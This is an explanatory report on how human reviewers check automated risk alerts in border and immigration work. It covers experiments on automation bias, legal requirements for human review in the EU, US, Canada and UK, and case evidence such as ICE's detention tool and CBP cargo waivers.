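AI estimates can influence experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts' final estimates were on average about halfway between their own unaided estimates and the AI's, and closer to the AI's under time pressure. This shift may be reasonable, since averaging two estimates often improves accuracy. If reviewers record their own estimate before seeing the AI's, a supervisor can see how much the AI changed it.

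Judging first can also make people too attached to their own answer. Hua's participants, who answered first, accepted only about half of the face-matching system's available corrections. Judging first works best when a formula combines the reviewer's judgement with the system's, or when the reviewer is at least as good as the system.

A targeting analyst sees a booking only because the system flagged it, so she can't judge the hit entirely independently. The agency can still hide the score and the rule until she has noted what kind of trip the booking suggests.

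### Teaching reviewers about the system's errors

Training could teach reviewers which mistakes a system makes and let them practise on examples. In Li and colleagues' second experiment, which was close to this, another 126 participants learned whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and practised with feedback after every photo. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. But they also lost trust in its predictions, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more good advice. Their final results were not significantly better than those of participants without the training.

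A warning is easier to give but improves decisions less. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments at Sandia in which online participants searched cloudy images for a letter T among similar shapes. A simulated detector drew a box around the shape it identified as the T. In two of the experiments, participants received different instructions before they started. The table averages the results for detectors that were right 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time.

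| Instruction | False alerts rejected | Missed targets found |
|---|---|---|
| Categorise all images correctly | 43% | 26% |
| Look out for the detector's errors | 59% | 37% |
| Look out for its false alerts | 47% | 29% |
| Look out for its misses | 43% | 31% |
| Images without a target matter most | 57% | 42% |

A general warning helped somewhat, but warnings about one type of error did very little. Participants found the most missed targets when the instructions made the images without a T most important, probably because they then searched the images that had no box. Baggage screeners could likewise look carefully at bags without an alarm.

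In the first experiment of the series, people without a detector found 74 percent of the targets. The second experiment used more reliable online workers, who had a detector that was right 90 percent of the time. They were more accurate overall than the first group, but they found only 52 percent of the targets that the detector missed. The detector seems to have given them less reason to keep searching.

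Expertise in the subject may protect people from a system's errors more than knowledge of the system does. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues compared a few of Sandia's nuclear experts with online novices as both groups searched photographs for cooling towers. Wrong outputs made the novices less accurate than they were without help, but the experts did no worse. The result is tentative because the study included so few experts.

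Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting such systems to produce more false alerts and fewer misses, because people correct false alerts more easily than misses. This makes sense for their tasks, which had many targets. But in the courier example, lowering the threshold to catch 8 more couriers would produce 40,000 more false alerts.

When fewer than half of a system's alarms are correct, Hügli and colleagues advise giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond. An instruction such as "always open the marked compartment" is easier to follow at the end of a shift than "remain vigilant". For targeting hits, the instruction could list the records an analyst must open before clearing anyone.

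### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can reduce either false referrals or missed threats, depending on which decisions she checks. In Hall's targeting centre, senior staff checked the matches that juniors had verified but not those that juniors had dismissed. The table applies each kind of check to the courier example, assuming that the second reviewer is as careful as the first and that their errors are independent.

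| Arrangement | Couriers examined | Ordinary travellers examined | Extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 81 | 500 | – |
| A second checks her referrals | 73 | 25 | 29 |
| A second checks her dismissals | 89 | 975 | 475 |

Having a second reviewer check referrals takes little time and spares hundreds of travellers an examination, but it lets 8 more couriers through. If the second reviewer checks dismissals instead, the agency finds 8 couriers, and each takes nearly 60 hours to find. An agency that wants a second reviewer to prevent misses has to have dismissals checked, at least for its most dangerous categories.

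Two reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent. A courier whose booking looked ordinary to the first analyst will probably look ordinary to the second. Wolfe's group had people search for rare targets in pairs, but this did not solve the problem of missed targets. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's conclusion, since labels supposedly from another person shifted volunteers' judgements of faces as much as labels from a computer. Gastelum and colleagues expect senior colleagues to weed out false alerts in nuclear inspection work, but they did not test this.

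### Sending only uncertain cases to people

Another option is to let the system decide the cases it is sure of and leave the rest to people. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) used an online fact-checking experiment to work out which cases the system should decide. An AI estimated the probability that each statement was true. For every level of that probability, the researchers compared how often people were right after seeing the estimate with how often they would have been right by following the AI.

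Suppose the AI gives a statement a 95 percent chance of being true. If the AI is calibrated, people who always follow it in such cases will be right 95 percent of the time. If people who see that figure and make their own decision are right only 88 percent of the time (an invented number), the system should decide. When the AI gives a 60 percent chance, people who follow it will be right 60 percent of the time, so if they would be right 70 percent of the time by making their own decision, they should decide instead.

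The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and refer the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's estimate on the referred cases added almost nothing. The estimate did help when people had to decide every case, and a signal with three levels worked about as well as an exact percentage. This mildly supports using red, amber and green ratings, such as those in Cerberus, provided the colours are calibrated.

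Participants gave the AI too little weight mainly because they overrated their own information. Radiologists made a similar mistake in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). On average, they performed no better with AI predictions, partly because they gave them too little weight. They did perform better when they had contextual information that the AI lacked. A targeting analyst who can search databases that the rule doesn't use has a similar advantage over the system.

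The fact-checking experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in 2026, the best policy would still be to refer some statements to people, but this would be only negligibly more accurate than using the AI alone. But public facts are easier for a language model to judge than a smuggler's intentions.

The method suits passport gates, which already open for clear matches and send the rest to an officer. It works poorly for targeting rules because most of their hits are false, so an agency can't automatically treat flagged travellers as couriers. The agency can automatically clear the least suspicious hits, but that has the same effect as raising the alert threshold.

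Automation also requires a reliable way to measure errors. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes releasing an AI's answers without review only when their error rate stays under a set limit. Experts would check the rate by evaluating a share of the answers. An agency could do this for summaries like the ones Ruth receives. It would struggle to measure errors among cleared travellers, because an expert who rereads a booking still doesn't know whether the passenger was carrying cocaine.

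### Marta's hit, before and after

Suppose the rule that flagged Marta performs like the courier system. Her hit now opens with a red box that reads "HIGH RISK: 75", followed by "late booking, cash, route" and her itinerary. The reviewer can clear her with one click but must fill in a six-field form to refer her. The table shows how a redesigned process would handle the same hit.

| Step | Before | After | Error it addresses |
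|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The hit arrives | Every active rule sends hits | The agency has switched off rules that found nothing in two years | Wasting time on useless hits |
| 2. The analyst reads the booking | The score is at the top | The score is hidden until she notes what the trip looks like | Reading the booking to fit the score |
| 3. She sees the reasons | Three short phrases | Each phrase links to the airline record or the recent seizures | Accepting a wrong or outdated reason |
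| 4. She sees the risk | "HIGH RISK: 75" | "About 1 in 112 of these hits is a courier" | Mistaking 75 points for 75 percent |
| 5. She sees known errors | Nothing | "Often flags urgent family trips. Misses couriers who book early." | Repeating the rule's mistakes |
| 6. She decides | Clearing takes less work | Either choice requires the best reason against it | Clearing a hit to save effort |
| 7. A colleague checks | Referrals only | Also dismissals marked "unsure", without the first conclusion | Dismissing a real courier |

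The analyst writes "family visit?", opens the airline record and sees that a neighbourhood travel agency took the cash. She then searches for the uncle's death notice and finds it. She writes down the best reason against clearing Marta, that a courier could use a real funeral as cover, and clears her anyway. The outcome for Marta is the same as before, but the extra steps are meant to help when the next passenger has 75 points and a family emergency the analyst can't confirm. Nobody has tested these steps together, and the separate experiments don't show whether the benefits would add up.

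### When hits arrive faster than people can check them

The redesigned process could itself create a backlog. If it takes five minutes per hit instead of three, an analyst handles 12 hits an hour instead of 20. If 15 arrive every hour, she could keep up under the old process, but under the new one she ends an eight-hour shift with 24 unread hits, or two hours of work, and some of those passengers may already have landed.

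Forcing steps, second review and judging first all fail under these conditions because each adds time to every case it covers. Even a 30-second wait per alert would add 84 hours across the 10,089 alerts in the courier example. Analysts who can't keep up will probably type "n/a" into the box for the opposing reason, leaving the agency with a record of careful thought that never took place. General warnings add no time per alert, but analysts would still lack the time to act on them.

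Calibrated figures and links to records work better. An analyst can read "1 in 112" in a second and open only the links for claims she doubts, although a busy analyst may open none.

Sending fewer cases to people is the only one of these remedies that shortens the queue. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model a similar problem on social media platforms, where software selects which posts people review. They argue that a system is inefficient if it doesn't account for changes in reviewers' capacity over time. The system also has to learn from verdicts that arrive late and cover only the posts it sent to reviewers.

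A targeting centre could likewise raise the alert threshold for low-harm offences when the queue is long and keep it unchanged for bombs. It would miss more smugglers, but managers would have chosen which risks to accept. Without such a policy, analysts make that choice by rushing through the alerts at the end of the list.

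## What role does the law give the human reviewer?

The law usually expects the reviewer to catch the system's errors and gives her the authority to reject its output. Rules on training, giving reasons and keeping records vary, and hardly any guarantee her enough time for each case. Much national security work falls outside the newer rules on AI.

### Five jobs for one person

Legislators often require a person in an automated process without stating what that person should do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that nobody can then judge whether the requirement works. They list nine roles this person might have, and five matter most for alerts: correcting errors, protecting dignity, giving reasons, bearing responsibility and stopping the system.

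The system can make three kinds of error. It has a fact wrong if the airline's record shows a one-way ticket but Marta bought a return. It lacks context if the record is accurate but she is flying to a funeral. It is biased if a rule flags mainly people of one nationality, even if the rule is statistically sound. Reviewers can find a wrong fact in a database, but they would struggle to find bias because they see one booking at a time.

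A reviewer may correct many errors and still miss many others. Michigan once used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud and take money from their wages, with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found that 93 percent of its accusations were wrong. Of the accusations that a person had reviewed, 44 percent were wrong. Michigan later agreed to involve people in every finding of fraud.

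Some European lawyers argue that a purely automated decision offends human dignity, because it treats a person as a set of data. A human review could help protect dignity even if it never changed a result. But Marta's review does little to protect hers, because she never meets the analyst or learns that anyone looked at her booking. Reasons matter more to travellers whom an agency turns away, because they need to know what to contest.

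It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible if she has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the decision, in the words of Crootof and colleagues. Without these, she becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for failures she couldn't prevent. After the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide. He had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, unaware that this removed several safeguards. Nobody responsible for developing or installing the system faced any known consequences.

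The power to stop a system is different from the power to reject one of its outputs. An analyst who sees "Mr Extra Seat" on seventy flights can dismiss all seventy hits, but the same hits will come back tomorrow unless she can also switch off the rule or get someone to repair the data.

The other four roles are slowing a process down, preserving jobs, linking the system to its users, and serving as proof that somebody has done something about the risk. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many reviewers now serve as this kind of proof, though they may still be effective in another role.

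Legal rules can also give agencies a reason to avoid human review. The US National Security Agency reportedly minimised human review of intercepted material on the theory that a "search" under the Constitution requires a human searcher. On that theory, having an analyst check the software's work would have created a constitutional problem that using software alone avoided.

### Every PNR match needs a person

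The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), usually called the PNR Directive, requires staff of the national passenger information unit to review each match individually "by non-automated means" before the unit sends it to the police or another authority. They must verify whether that authority needs to act under national law, which is a broader question than whether two records match. For example, a match may correctly identify a man on a watchlist, but the authority may have no reason to act because the court case that put him there ended last year.

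The directive's second safeguard applies to the authority that receives the match. That authority, including its port officers, may not take a decision that seriously affects a passenger only because of the automated result.

In *Ligue des droits humains*, a Belgian case decided on 21 June 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the PNR Directive but limited its powers to what is strictly necessary. For example, a country may not collect and screen PNR data on all flights within the EU unless it faces a real terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) that the directive survived at all.

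The Court was troubled by how many matches reviewers had found to be wrong, and it tightened the requirements for review. Governments must give reviewers clear and precise rules, and each unit must set objective criteria for its staff. Reviewers use these criteria to check whether a match concerns someone who may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime. They also check that the automated processing was not discriminatory. The unit must keep records so that others can verify that its work is lawful, and the receiving authority should, where appropriate, prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the automated result.

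These requirements would change the Mohammed Ali case in Hall's targeting centre. "Thousands of people share this name and date" could be an objective criterion if the unit defined what counts as a common name, but "An afghan wouldn't want to go to Northern Iraq" could not. With a written criterion, the processor would have checked the passport record instead.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review, because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. It added that if nobody can tell why a program produced a match, the reviewer can't check it properly and the passenger can't challenge it in court.

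Lawyers disagree about how much machine learning the judgment allows. Kuşkonmaz, in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, reads it as a de facto ban. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, calls the relevant passage "rather ambiguous" and suggests it may allow machine learning under very strict conditions.

Suppose a program learns from past seizures that a certain airport is worth 30 points. Analysts examine the figure, approve it and keep it unchanged until the next review. The Court's wording seems to permit this, because the program hasn't changed anything without human review. A fixed model with thousands of weights that nobody can explain would also satisfy the wording, but it would defeat its purpose. This narrow reading is therefore safe only for models simple enough for a reviewer to follow.

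### ETIAS divides the review between two units

The 2018 regulation that created ETIAS, the planned travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa, gives human reviewers a role only after the automated check produces a hit.

1. Software compares an application with EU, Europol and Interpol data, a special watchlist and a set of screening rules. If there is no hit, it issues the authorisation and nobody looks at the application.
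2. If there is a hit, staff at the ETIAS Central Unit, part of the EU border agency Frontex, have up to 12 hours to check whether the applicant's data really correspond to it. If they don't, the system issues the authorisation.
3. If the data correspond, or doubts remain, the file goes to the national unit of the responsible country, which decides.

The Central Unit can clear an applicant but can't refuse one. Its staff therefore have the same one-sided power as the junior processors Hall interviewed. Nobody rechecked the matches that those processors wrongly dismissed.

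The national unit's discretion depends on the type of hit. It must refuse an applicant whose passport has been reported lost or stolen, or who has an entry ban recorded in the EU's police and border database. For other hits, it weighs the risk. It may never decide automatically on the basis of a screening rule and must assess each applicant individually. Refused applicants receive the reasons and can appeal.

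Reviewers would have more time than an analyst who must act while a plane is in the air. According to austria.info's *ETIAS*, most applicants should get an answer within minutes and the rest within four days. The unit can take up to 14 more days if it needs more information, or up to 30 if it invites the applicant to an interview.

None of this is happening yet, because ETIAS has not started. The EU had planned to start it in the last quarter of 2026 but dropped that target, as Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August. In mid-November, the official website still described the system as not operational and gave no start date, according to Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*. Since the EU has promised several months' notice, ETIAS will not be operating in December 2026. Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku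 uniju!* reports that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has told governments to expect it in 2027.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates the design of the system as well as the reviewer's work. It classes several border uses as high-risk, including software that assesses whether a traveller poses a security, health or irregular migration risk. Software that identifies people at the border is also high-risk, except when it verifies travel documents.

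Under Article 14, the company or agency that builds a high-risk system must make effective human oversight possible. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge of oversight has to be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
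- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the agency that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. A general warning about errors helped only somewhat in the Sandia experiments. The Act doesn't mention the opposite error, algorithm aversion, even though that was the main problem in the European Commission's own test of human oversight.

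Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera that compares everyone in a terminal with a gallery of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover passport gates because they only check whether a traveller is the person in her passport.

The two-person rule reduces false matches but increases missed ones. The Sydney passport officers accepted 14 percent of fraudulent photos and rejected 6 percent of valid ones. If two such officers judged independently and both had to accept a photo, they would accept only 2 percent of the fraudulent photos but reject 12 percent of the valid ones. In a terminal, fewer innocent people would be wrongly stopped, but more wanted people would be missed.

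Border, migration, asylum and police authorities are exempt from the requirement that a second person confirm a match if EU or national law treats that requirement as disproportionate. An agency can't exempt itself because it is too busy. The rest of Article 14 still applies, so one competent person must still be able to reject the match.

Many targeting rules may not count as AI, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. If an analyst chose all the points that made Marta a hit, Article 14 probably doesn't cover her case, and she has to rely on the PNR Directive. The *Ligue des droits humains* judgment makes such written rules the safer choice for a passenger information unit, so the two laws overlap less than one might expect.

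The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If Ruth worked for a European defence ministry, her tanker software would normally be exempt.

### Which date binds border systems?

New border systems must comply from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists migration among the fields with the December 2027 date. A later date, 2 August 2028, applies to AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety law, such as machinery.

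Older systems have longer to comply. The table combines the Act's transition rules with the dates in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| System | Has to comply by |
|---|---|
| New risk-scoring or identification system at a border | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a product covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk system a public authority already uses | 2 August 2030 |
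| AI in the EU's existing large databases | 31 December 2030 |

An authority that significantly changes the design of an older system loses the extra time. The large databases include the Schengen Information System, the visa database, the asylum fingerprint database, the Entry/Exit System and ETIAS. Gulf News' *ETIAS pushed back again, Europe gives no new launch date* says the Entry/Exit System has been fully operational since 10 April 2026. As first adopted, the Act set the 2030 deadline for AI components in service before 2 August 2027. Narcity cites a Polish newspaper report that Warsaw is planning for ETIAS to launch between April and June 2027. If it does and the cut-off still stands, any AI in ETIAS could run for more than three years before Article 14 applies to it.

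The postponement covers both the design duties and the duties of the agency using the system. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* identifies the postponed requirements as Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 14 and 26. Until those requirements apply, the PNR Directive and the Court's judgment continue to bind passenger information units.

The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures that support this understanding. A border agency could probably satisfy the new wording with an online course, even if its analysts learned nothing about the system they use.

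### The United States regulates agencies more than reviewers

The US has no general statute like the AI Act. Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to comply.

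An agency must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight and intervention. It must also offer people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. If a system does not meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

Whether a system counts as high-impact depends largely on the word "principal". A system can be high-impact even if a person oversees it, so an agency can't avoid the memorandum just by adding a reviewer. But the agency could argue that a targeting hit is only a lead and that the officer's later checks are the principal basis for the examination. That argument is reasonable if an analyst researches the hit for twenty minutes, but much weaker if an officer reads a score while a driver waits.

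The Department of Homeland Security, which includes Customs and Border Protection, bars staff from using AI output as the sole basis for arrests, searches and other enforcement actions (Directive 139-08, January 2025). Its 2023 directive on face recognition (026-11) applied the same principle to face matches and required a trained person to review a possible match first. The department may no longer apply the 2023 directive, so it is not a reliable guide to what officers must do today.

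The department also publishes an inventory of its AI uses. In December 2024 it listed 158 active uses and classed 39 of them as affecting rights or safety, using categories from an earlier memorandum. This classification affects the reviewer because the requirements for training and oversight apply only to systems that the agency has put in the regulated category.

M-25-21 doesn't cover national security systems. The Biden administration wrote a separate framework for them in October 2024. It barred agencies from letting AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status or entry to the country, and from circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a clear warning to the reader. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the framework and ordered a review of actions taken under it, so analysts can't assume these prohibitions still hold.

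Directive 203, which sets the nine analytic standards, is older than the AI rules and applies to reports however an analyst produces them. If Ruth worked for a US agency and pasted a machine-written paragraph into a report, she would still have to describe its sources and separate information from assumptions.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, bases the reviewer's role on the system's impact level. An agency answers a questionnaire about its system, and the answers determine which of four levels applies. The border agency's published impact assessments come from this process. At the two lower levels, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, people must intervene at specified points and make the final decision, and the agency must explain refusals.

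Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems developed or bought after April 2020 that make or support administrative decisions, but it exempts national security systems. Canada has used scenarios to target air passengers since 2010. The directive may therefore not cover this targeting, even though it would cover a newer tool that affects travellers less.

British law focuses on the decision rather than the system. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. If an automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the person concerned can learn about it, comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Authorities that process data for law enforcement can set these safeguards aside for reasons such as national security or protecting an investigation, but a person must then reconsider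 the decision as soon as practicable.

A clerk who approves every output without reading it would not provide meaningful involvement. It is less clear whether Marta's referral would be significant enough to qualify. A refusal of entry surely is, but an agency could argue that a few questions at the airport are not. If that argument held, these provisions wouldn't require anyone to review her hit, and the Home Office's assurance that Cerberus will never be the only reason for an examination would go beyond their requirements. For airline data, Britain adopted the PNR Directive's individual review in 2018 regulations.

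### What each rule requires of the reviewer

The table compares the rules where they apply in full. "Not set" means the rule contains no specific requirement, although general data protection or administrative law may impose one.

| Rule | Authority to override | Competence | Time | Reasons | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNR Directive, with the 2022 judgment | Unit can stop any match | Clear rules and review criteria | Not set | Passenger must be able to understand enough to go to court | Required |
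| ETIAS | Central Unit can clear, national unit decides most cases | Adequate resources | Maximum only | Required for refusals | Required |
| EU AI Act | Explicit, and includes stopping the system | Competence, training and support | Not set | Explanation of many decisions on request | Automatic logs |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Suitable human intervention | Training and assessment | Not set | Review and appeal, where appropriate | Impact assessment and inventory |
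| Canada, two higher levels | Person makes the final decision | Training | Not set | Required for refusals | Published impact assessment |
| UK Act of 2025 | On request, for significant automated decisions | "Meaningful" involvement | Not set | Information and a chance to contest | Not set |

Authority to override is the best protected of the five. An agency gives up little by granting it, since a reviewer with a long queue may rarely use it. Giving reviewers enough time is harder, and the only figures in the table are the ETIAS limits on how long a review may take. These limits protect applicants from long waits but push reviewers to finish sooner. The AI Act's requirement of "support" could be read to include enough staff, although the Act doesn't specify review times or caseloads.

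The law mostly requires an agency to give reasons when it refuses something. Under most of these rules, an analyst who clears a courier in ten seconds does not have to explain the decision to anyone. The records that the Court of Justice requires could reveal such decisions, but their purpose is to show that the processing was lawful, and a careless decision to clear someone may well be lawful.

The imbalance makes sense for laws that protect individuals from the state. Wrongly sending a traveller for a search affects that person's rights, but nobody in particular has a right to have a smuggler caught. An agency could still meet every requirement in the table while its reviewers missed most of the real threats in their queue.

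## Does human review work as a check in practice?

Human review changes what happens to many people and shipments, but agencies can rarely show that the changes are improvements. In the best-documented case, US immigration officers objected to a risk tool far more often when it rated someone low-risk than high-risk. Elsewhere, the records are too poor or too secret for outsiders to tell which errors reviewers caught.

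### Overriding a detention tool in one direction

In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports people, decide whom to hold in custody. Koulish and Evans (2022) explain in *Punishing with Impunity* that the department meant the tool to curb detention by limiting it to people who might abscond or endanger the public.

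The tool rated each person on both risks, then recommended detention or release, or left the decision to a supervisor. Officers could object if they gave written reasons, and supervisors could overrule the recommendation. Outsiders did not know how the scoring worked until Evans and Koulish published the method in *Manipulating Risk* (2020).

In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) analysed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, which they obtained under freedom of information law. The table shows how often officers objected, by how dangerous the tool rated the person.

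| Version of the tool | Objections in low-risk cases | Objections in high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (from 2012) | 33% | 18% |
| 6.3 (2015–16) | 20% | 2% |

A chart in the same paper shows the same pattern with slightly different numbers. By 2016, officers almost never objected to a high-risk rating but still objected to one in five low-risk ratings.

Koulish and Calvo call this a punitive bias. They used a statistical method that splits the gap between two groups of cases into a part explained by recorded differences and an unexplained part. In version 6.3, the gap was 19 percentage points. About 9 points came from differences such as the office's caseload and the person's risk of absconding, and the researchers attribute the other 10 to officers' attitudes. That may overstate the effect of attitudes, because the model left out most of what an officer reads in a file. An officer who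 objects to a low rating because of something the tool ignores could be right.

The timing of the objections is harder to explain that way. On 26 September 2016, the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president. Over a 44-day period around that date, officers objected to 26 percent of low-risk ratings. They objected to 43.5 percent on the Tuesday after the endorsement and 53.1 percent on the Wednesday. There were only about 115 low-risk ratings a day, but chance would rarely produce a jump that large, and people's files probably did not become so much more worrying overnight.

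ICE responded to officers' objections by changing its risk assessment tool. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* reports on a 2015 review in which the Department of Homeland Security acknowledged that the tool had made no recommendation in nearly 20 percent of cases in its first year, and that officers had overridden nearly 22 percent of its decisions. After ICE changed the tool in 2014, the override rate fell to 7.6 percent.

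In the published version of their study, Koulish and Calvo found that larger gaps between objections in low-risk and high-risk cases led to more punitive scoring in later versions of the tool. The agency had reduced disagreement partly by making the tool more like the officers it was supposed to restrain, so those two override rates alone don't show that the tool had become more accurate.

In 2017, ICE removed the release recommendation. Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* found that releases then fell from about 10 percent of decisions to about 5 percent. Officers could still release people, and some did, but supervisors became more likely to overrule them. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group that sued ICE for its records, says the program now recommends detention for everyone and officers have to override it manually to release anyone. Hausman's study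 supports the claim that ICE removed the release option, and suggests that an officer's power to override the program matters less when a supervisor can reverse each override.

None of these studies shows how many of the overrides were mistakes. Someone in custody can't miss a court date, so nobody finds out whether an officer detained them unnecessarily. But if an officer releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake may make the news. This difference could lead officers to override mostly in favor of detention, even if they had no political views.

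### Waived cargo examinations

Unlike targeting analysts, officers who review sea cargo for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) need a reason to let a high-risk shipment through without a scan. Software adds up weighted risk factors, much as in Marta's case, and places every high-risk shipment on hold. The officer must then have it scanned unless it meets one of the standard exceptions in CBP policy. An officer can also request a waiver for a specific reason, such as that the shipper only shares a name with someone on a terrorist watchlist, but the port director or a deputy has to approve it.

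GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2015) examined how officers used this power between 2009 and 2013. Fewer than 1 percent of about 11.6 million shipments a year were high-risk, and according to CBP's data, officers examined more than 90 percent of those. The auditors and officers at four targeting units then reviewed 40 shipments that the data listed as waived.

| What had really happened to the 40 "waived" shipments | Number |
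|---|---|
| Officers had waived the examination | 28 |
| Officers had examined the shipment but not recorded it | 3 |
| Officers had neither examined nor waived it | 2 |
| It was not high-risk on arrival, or never came | 7 |

The auditors also checked 40 shipments listed as neither examined nor waived, and only 2 belonged there. GAO chose the units and shipments deliberately, not at random, so these figures don't give a national error rate. But an agency with records like these can't determine how often its reviewers override the system.

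The problem arose partly because CBP's policy named the standard exceptions without defining them. Each unit had developed its own definitions from experience, so one port might scan a container that another would have waived. Some officers also recorded specific reasons under the wrong menu option because they didn't know about a 2007 memo explaining which one to choose. The policy told officers to use waivers for specific reasons "judiciously", but CBP could not check whether they did because it could not separate those waivers from the routine ones.

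In CBP's self-inspections, ports checked no more than 20 shipments for each question on a worksheet, regardless of how much cargo they handled. The agency calculated its compliance rate from the number of worksheets with errors, so a port that had mishandled one shipment counted the same as a port that had mishandled 20. The rate was above 93 percent in 2011 and 2012, which CBP took as a reason to inspect every second year instead of every year.

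The department agreed with all four of GAO's public recommendations, and GAO later reported that CBP had issued a new policy with criteria for waivers. The department's own inspectors found similar weaknesses. They reported that officers at the Houston seaport generally followed the policy but could document their waivers better (DHS OIG, 2015). In a separate review of rail cargo, DHS OIG found that officers did not always use the required targeting criteria or record their examination results.

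These checks all concerned procedure. GAO checked whether officers had followed the waiver policy, not whether any waived containers held a weapon. A decade later, GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025) still called for more work to assess whether the department's approach to ships and cargo was effective.

### Explaining a rejection but not an acceptance

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend enforcement action against people who may have no right to stay in Britain. Depending on the rules a team uses, it might suggest preparing someone's removal or cutting off their access to benefits. People wrote the rules, and the Home Office says the tool uses no machine learning.

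Most public information about IPIC comes from *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint to Britain's data protection regulator by the campaign group Privacy International, which draws on training manuals disclosed by the Home Office. In the version the manuals describe, a caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation and has to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. Some versions also allow more time to reverse a rejection than an acceptance.

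Privacy International argues that this design encourages caseworkers to approve recommendations without much thought, especially when they have a backlog to clear. The manuals are good evidence of the design, but they don't show how it affects caseworkers. In its own evaluation, the Home Office recorded an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier ways of working. Caseworkers may have become less critical, or the tool may have been finding more suitable cases. The Home Office also noted that people who rejected a recommendation chose the reason "not listed" too often, so even the required explanations may be uninformative.

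The Home Office says its decisions are not automated because a person reviews every recommendation, and that the tool passes work to the right team without deciding the case. Its manuals tell caseworkers to check other databases first and to accept a recommendation only when it is appropriate. In November 2024, the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled that the Home Office could withhold some details of the rules because they concerned the operation of immigration controls (ICO, 2024). During that case, the Home Office told the ICO that the tool saves staff from "searching for the next suitable action". The ruling did not address whether the reviews work, and there seems to be no published figure for how often caseworkers reject a recommendation.

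A second Home Office tool, for people on immigration bail with GPS ankle tags, could recommend keeping the tag or switching to a handheld tracker, but not ending tracking. The Home Office says it used the tool in every review between May and August 2023. Tracking ended in 0.9 percent of those 1,768 reviews. Privacy International takes this as a sign of poor review, though the rate would also be low if nearly all the tracking conditions were justified.

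According to the training materials, a quality checker could send back a caseworker's decision to move someone from an ankle tag to the lighter device, but only gave feedback if the caseworker had kept the tag. The Home Office says it stopped using the automated tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it saved time. Privacy International doubts that the Home Office stopped using it, citing a letter from May 2024 that mentions an automated recommendation.

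### A face match on the street

Most of the evidence on Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app for US immigration officers, comes from the press. An officer photographs someone's face with a phone, and the app searches government photographs and returns a possible name and immigration details. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in 2025. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told the site that ICE treated a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that officers could disregard a birth certificate that contradicted it.

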